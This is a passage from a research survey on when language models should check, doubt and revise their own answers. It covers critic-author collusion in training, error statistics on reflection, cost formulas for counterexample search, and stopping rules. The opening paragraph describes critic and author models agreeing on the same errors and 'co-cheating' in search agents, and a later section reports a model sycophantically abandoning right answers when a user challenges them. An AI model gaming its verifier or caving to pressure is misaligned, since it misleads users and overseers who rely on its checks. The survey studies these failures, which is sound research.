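A critic and an author can also come to agree on the same mistake. Separating them only partly helps. In ExecCritic, the test writer never sees the repair, but both agents read the same description and may misunderstand it in the same way. DeepSeekMath-V2's prover began as a copy of its verifier, so the two may miss the same errors, and in the last two rounds of training, models alone labeled the new proofs. *False Frontiers* (2026) calls a related problem in search agents "co-cheating". It examines the training history of the model that answers the questions, because that model's answers determine the question writer's reward. Occasional checks against trusted answers, like ZeroCoder's ten problems, can reveal when agreement no longer indicates correctness.

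A system that generates the errors its critics practice on can make those errors too easy to find. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains one role to insert bugs and another to fix them. The inserter loses reward for bugs that the fixer always or never fixes, and gains reward for bugs that the fixer sometimes fixes. This discourages trivial bugs, but a bug of the right difficulty can still be unlike the mistakes programmers make. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) partly addresses this by turning failed repairs into new bugs, so some of the bugs are an agent's own mistakes. A developer could also test the critic on natural errors kept out of training. If the critic keeps getting better at finding planted errors but not natural ones, it is learning to recognize signs that an error was planted.

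## How much effort to spend on disproof

Looking for a counterexample takes computing power, and a model that doubts its answers may give up correct ones. Reasoning models already use much of their output to check their own work, so the results of that checking are a useful baseline.

### What models' own checks achieve

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait", and keeps going. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each candidate answer, and the text between one candidate and the next counted as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left a right answer right or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

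The 90% figure overstates how wasteful the checks were, because no check can correct an answer that is already right. A thorough search that found no counterexample would also count as confirmation, even though it is a reason for more confidence. The small gain in accuracy is better evidence that these checks catch few mistakes.

Reflection can be worth paying for even when it improves accuracy only slightly. Kang and colleagues trained one small model to spot candidate answers and another to predict which questions would benefit from reflection, then used them to stop Qwen3-8B at its first or third candidate. This saved 24.5% of the tokens, or about 3,700 per problem, but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%, which is about a fifth more errors. Without early stopping, the model had used roughly 128,000 more tokens for each extra right answer. At a dollar per million tokens, that is 13 cents,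 which is less than many errors cost.

Training on reflections did not teach models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. They also varied the share of training solutions that corrected a mistake, from none to all. The models' chance of following a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend.

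Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It improved the first answers of two models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflections grew by at most 0.3 points. This is unsurprising because such training usually rewards only the final answer.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined what DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed five answers, all by correcting the format, while QwQ's fixed none and made three right answers wrong. The paper then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to fix a wrong answer, cut off the reasoning after that answer, and prompted the model to find its mistake and change its approach. The model then reached the right answer in 43 of them. The experiment used only answers known to be wrong, so it couldn't show how often the prompt would spoil right ones. It also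 didn't compare the prompt with a fresh attempt, which might have solved many of the same problems.

Models from 2026 revise their answers more usefully, but still unreliably. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. It compared the first and last answers in each model's visible reasoning. The table shows percentages for five of the models.

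| Model | First answer right | Wrong first answers repaired | Right first answers lost | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 58.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55.3 |

These figures cover only puzzles for which the visible reasoning contained both answers, and some of the samples are small. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged about 105 characters per puzzle, so it may have made many of its revisions in hidden reasoning. It also had very few correct first answers that it could have changed to wrong ones.

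When models noticed a conflict between their answer and the evidence, they made no effective revision in between a third and two-thirds of those traces, depending on the model.

### When to search before proving

Since most checks change nothing, some researchers have tried to skip the useless ones. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19% without any training, and accuracy stayed about the same. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead looked up similar checks from the model's past work and skipped a new check if the earlier ones had rarely found an error. This saved up to 20% of the tokens at similar accuracy. Without this method, the models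 reflected most on the easiest set of problems, where there were the fewest errors to find.

The same reasoning gives a rule for deciding whether to look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Suppose a claim is false with probability *q*. A search costs *s* and, if the claim is false, finds a counterexample with probability *d*. A proof attempt costs *p*. Going straight to the proof costs *p*. Searching first costs *s*, plus *p* unless the search succeeds, which averages *s* + (1 − *qd*)*p*. Searching first is therefore cheaper when

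*s* < *q* · *d* · *p*.

With *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5 and *p* = $10, a search is worth up to $1. These probabilities are plausible for formal statements. At least a fifth of DeepSeek-Prover's translated statements were wrong, and Isabelle's tools refuted about half of Bulwahn's altered theorems within 30 seconds each. Thirty seconds of computing costs far less than a dollar, so it makes sense to run these tools on every statement.

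The rule assumes that the prover gives up if the proof attempt fails. A prover that would then look for a counterexample anyway has a reason to try the proof first, because a successful proof makes the search unnecessary. Let *r* be the chance of proving the claim if it is true. Searching first saves *p* with probability *qd*, and proving first saves *s* with probability (1 − *q*)*r*. Searching first is better when

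*qd*/*s* > (1 − *q*)*r*/*p*,

so the prover should start with whichever step has the higher chance of settling the question per dollar. If it can prove every true claim, the limit in the example rises from $1 to $1.25. If it can prove only half of them, the limit is $2.50.

An empty search lowers the chance that the claim is false to

*q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*).

In the example, the chance that the claim is false falls from 20% to 0.1/0.9, or 11%, which is still too high to treat the claim as established. The next search is also worth less, because it is less likely to find anything. The table applies the first rule to repeated searches.

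| Empty searches so far | Chance that the claim is false | Most that the next search is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $1.00 |
| 1 | 11% | $0.56 |
| 2 | 6% | $0.29 |
| 3 | 3% | $0.15 |

This table is optimistic because it assumes every search is equally likely to succeed. In practice, false claims that survive one search tend to be harder to refute, like the few UOJ-Bench programs that Gemini 3 Pro could not break with repeated attempts. A second search should therefore use a different method or a different kind of input.

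Often the model gives its answer without going on to prove it. A search for a disproof is then useful because it can stop people from acting on a false claim. If acting on a false claim would cost *L*, the search is worth up to *qdL*. With the same probabilities as before, a search for a bug that would cost $500 is worth up to $50.

This calculation assumes that the search never leads the model to reject a true claim. If it does so with probability *f*, at a cost of *C* each time, the value of the search falls to

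*qdL* − (1 − *q*)*fC*.

When most claims are true, even a small *f* can make this negative, and then the search does harm even if it takes no compute.

### What unchecked doubt costs

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. It then reviews every answer, wrongly overturning 10% of the right ones and repairing 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it loses eight and gains four, so its accuracy falls to 76%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* is now the share of wrong answers repaired and *h* the share of right answers lost, accuracy changes by

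(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

The review leaves accuracy unchanged when *h* = *r*(1 − *a*)/*a*, so at the same repair rate, a more accurate model needs a reviewer that spoils a smaller share of its right answers. If the review repairs 20% of the wrong answers, a model that starts at 80% accuracy can lose up to 5% of its right answers before its accuracy falls, but one that starts at 95% can lose only about 1%.

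Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models frequently failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback, as recounted in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Some earlier reports of success had relied on the correct answers during revision. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which used older models, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected only 17% of its own errors, while two weaker models corrected 27% and 29%. At that rate, the DeepSeek model's accuracy would fall if it changed more than about 1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

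Zhang's own study covers 29 open-weight models. Asking the models to revise their answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about whether correlations support a causal claim. Zhang could check the individual answers behind only two of these results, so the counts are a rough guide.

A competent reviewer can still lower accuracy when most of the answers it reviews are already right. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5% of its right ones wrong. But 89% of its answers were right at the start, so it lost 159 right answers and corrected only 122 wrong ones. On GSM8K, the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers, and it lost 19% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25 points, because only 17% of its answers were right at the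 start.

The same calculation shows that the gains on rebus puzzles may not carry over to easier tasks. If Qwen 3.8 Max started with 90% of its answers right, and corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates as on the puzzles, its accuracy would fall by 3 points. The rates would probably differ on an easier task, so we would need to measure them there before predicting the effect.

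Telling a model to doubt itself more strongly can make its answers less accurate. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same answers to the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The smallest loss came from a neutral request to double-check the answer and keep it unless the passage clearly contradicted it. When the instructions encouraged switching more strongly, the increase in right answers lost was larger than the increase in wrong answers corrected.

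It also matters whether a model responds to doubt by reworking the problem or by just changing its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had a simulated user challenge models' answers to arithmetic questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Of the replies with such work, 85% to 94% ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Both models ran without extended reasoning, and the doubt came from a user, so they might behave differently when reviewing their own work unprompted.

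Some recent models lose very few right answers on a second pass. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests how well models classify astronomical events, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected errors without losing any right answers, while GPT-5.4 lost some. But 35 cases are too few to show that Opus's loss rate is below the 1% that is tolerable for a highly accurate model.

### Why a checked counterexample removes the loss

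A correct answer has no counterexample, so *h* is zero if a model may change its answer only after a program that tests the right condition confirms a counterexample. In the example with 80% accuracy, where the model repairs 20% of its wrong answers, accuracy would then rise to 84% instead of falling to 76%. The requirement will block some good revisions, because the model can't always express a mistake as a case that a program can check. But even if it blocked half of them, accuracy would reach 82%.

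The replacement answer may also be wrong. This doesn't lower accuracy, because the original answer was wrong too.

Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models did the checking themselves. One of their tasks was the kind of logic problem that Nitpick passes to a SAT solver, where a proposed solution is easy to check. On this task, the second pass changed at most 2.1% of all items from right to wrong for any of the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and none of its right answers became wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of the items but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

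The loss returns if the checker tests the wrong thing, as with the faulty unit tests in the ExecCritic study or a statement formalized incorrectly in Lean. So before changing anything, the model or its user has to check whether the task requires the condition that failed.

### When to stop

No study has tested a complete stopping rule, but these results suggest a different procedure for each kind of task.

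When a program can test the claim, a developer should always start with a few seconds of random and small systematic inputs. These catch most of the easy mistakes, as they did in Ravi and Coblenz's study. If nothing fails, the developer can estimate *d* by planting a few realistic errors and counting how many the same search finds. If the search misses most of them, the generator needs to be improved. The search should end when another round would cost more than *qdL*. Until then, the agent should change the program only in response to a failure that it can reproduce and that violates the requirements.

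For a formal statement, the first step is again an automatic tool such as Quickcheck, followed by a short attempt at disproof within the *qdp* limit, and then the proof. If the proof attempt fails, the prover should reconsider. Suppose it proves 70% of the true statements that it attempts. In the example, the empty search had lowered the chance of falsity to 11%, and the failed proof raises it to

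0.11/(0.11 + 0.89 × 0.3) ≈ 29%.

A new search is now worth up to about $1.50, if it is as likely to succeed as the first. But the statement is still more likely true than false, so the prover has no reason to give up on the proof for good. It can alternate between attempting a proof and attempting a disproof, raising the budget each time, until Lean accepts either or the money runs out. If the money runs out, it should report the statement as undecided.

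When the answer is only prose, one review is usually enough. The model should keep its answer unless it can point to a specific contradiction, and it should use tools for anything a program can check, such as a calculation or a link. The program should also enforce the result. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 used a link checker to correct its references and ended with 0.6% dead links. GPT-5-nano used the same checker but kept proposing links that had already failed, for up to 14 rounds, and ended with 7.5%. A program could have deleted the failed links after one round.

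Further rounds of self-criticism may just repeat the mistake. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had eight models write original trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. After the models reflected on their failures and tried again, the share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen because only the rejected questions got another try. Of 120 classifiable failures, 97 were followed by another failure of the same kind. When a fault comes back after one revision, passing the work to a person or another model makes more sense than asking for a third attempt.

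Before letting a model replace its own prose answers, a developer should measure *r* and *h* on answers that experts have already graded. If the model overturns none of 200 right answers, its true loss rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a model with 95% accuracy that repairs a fifth of its errors would spoil more answers than it repairs. To rule out a loss rate above 1%, the developer needs about 300 right answers with none overturned. Until then, the model can show its objection next to the original answer and let the reader decide.
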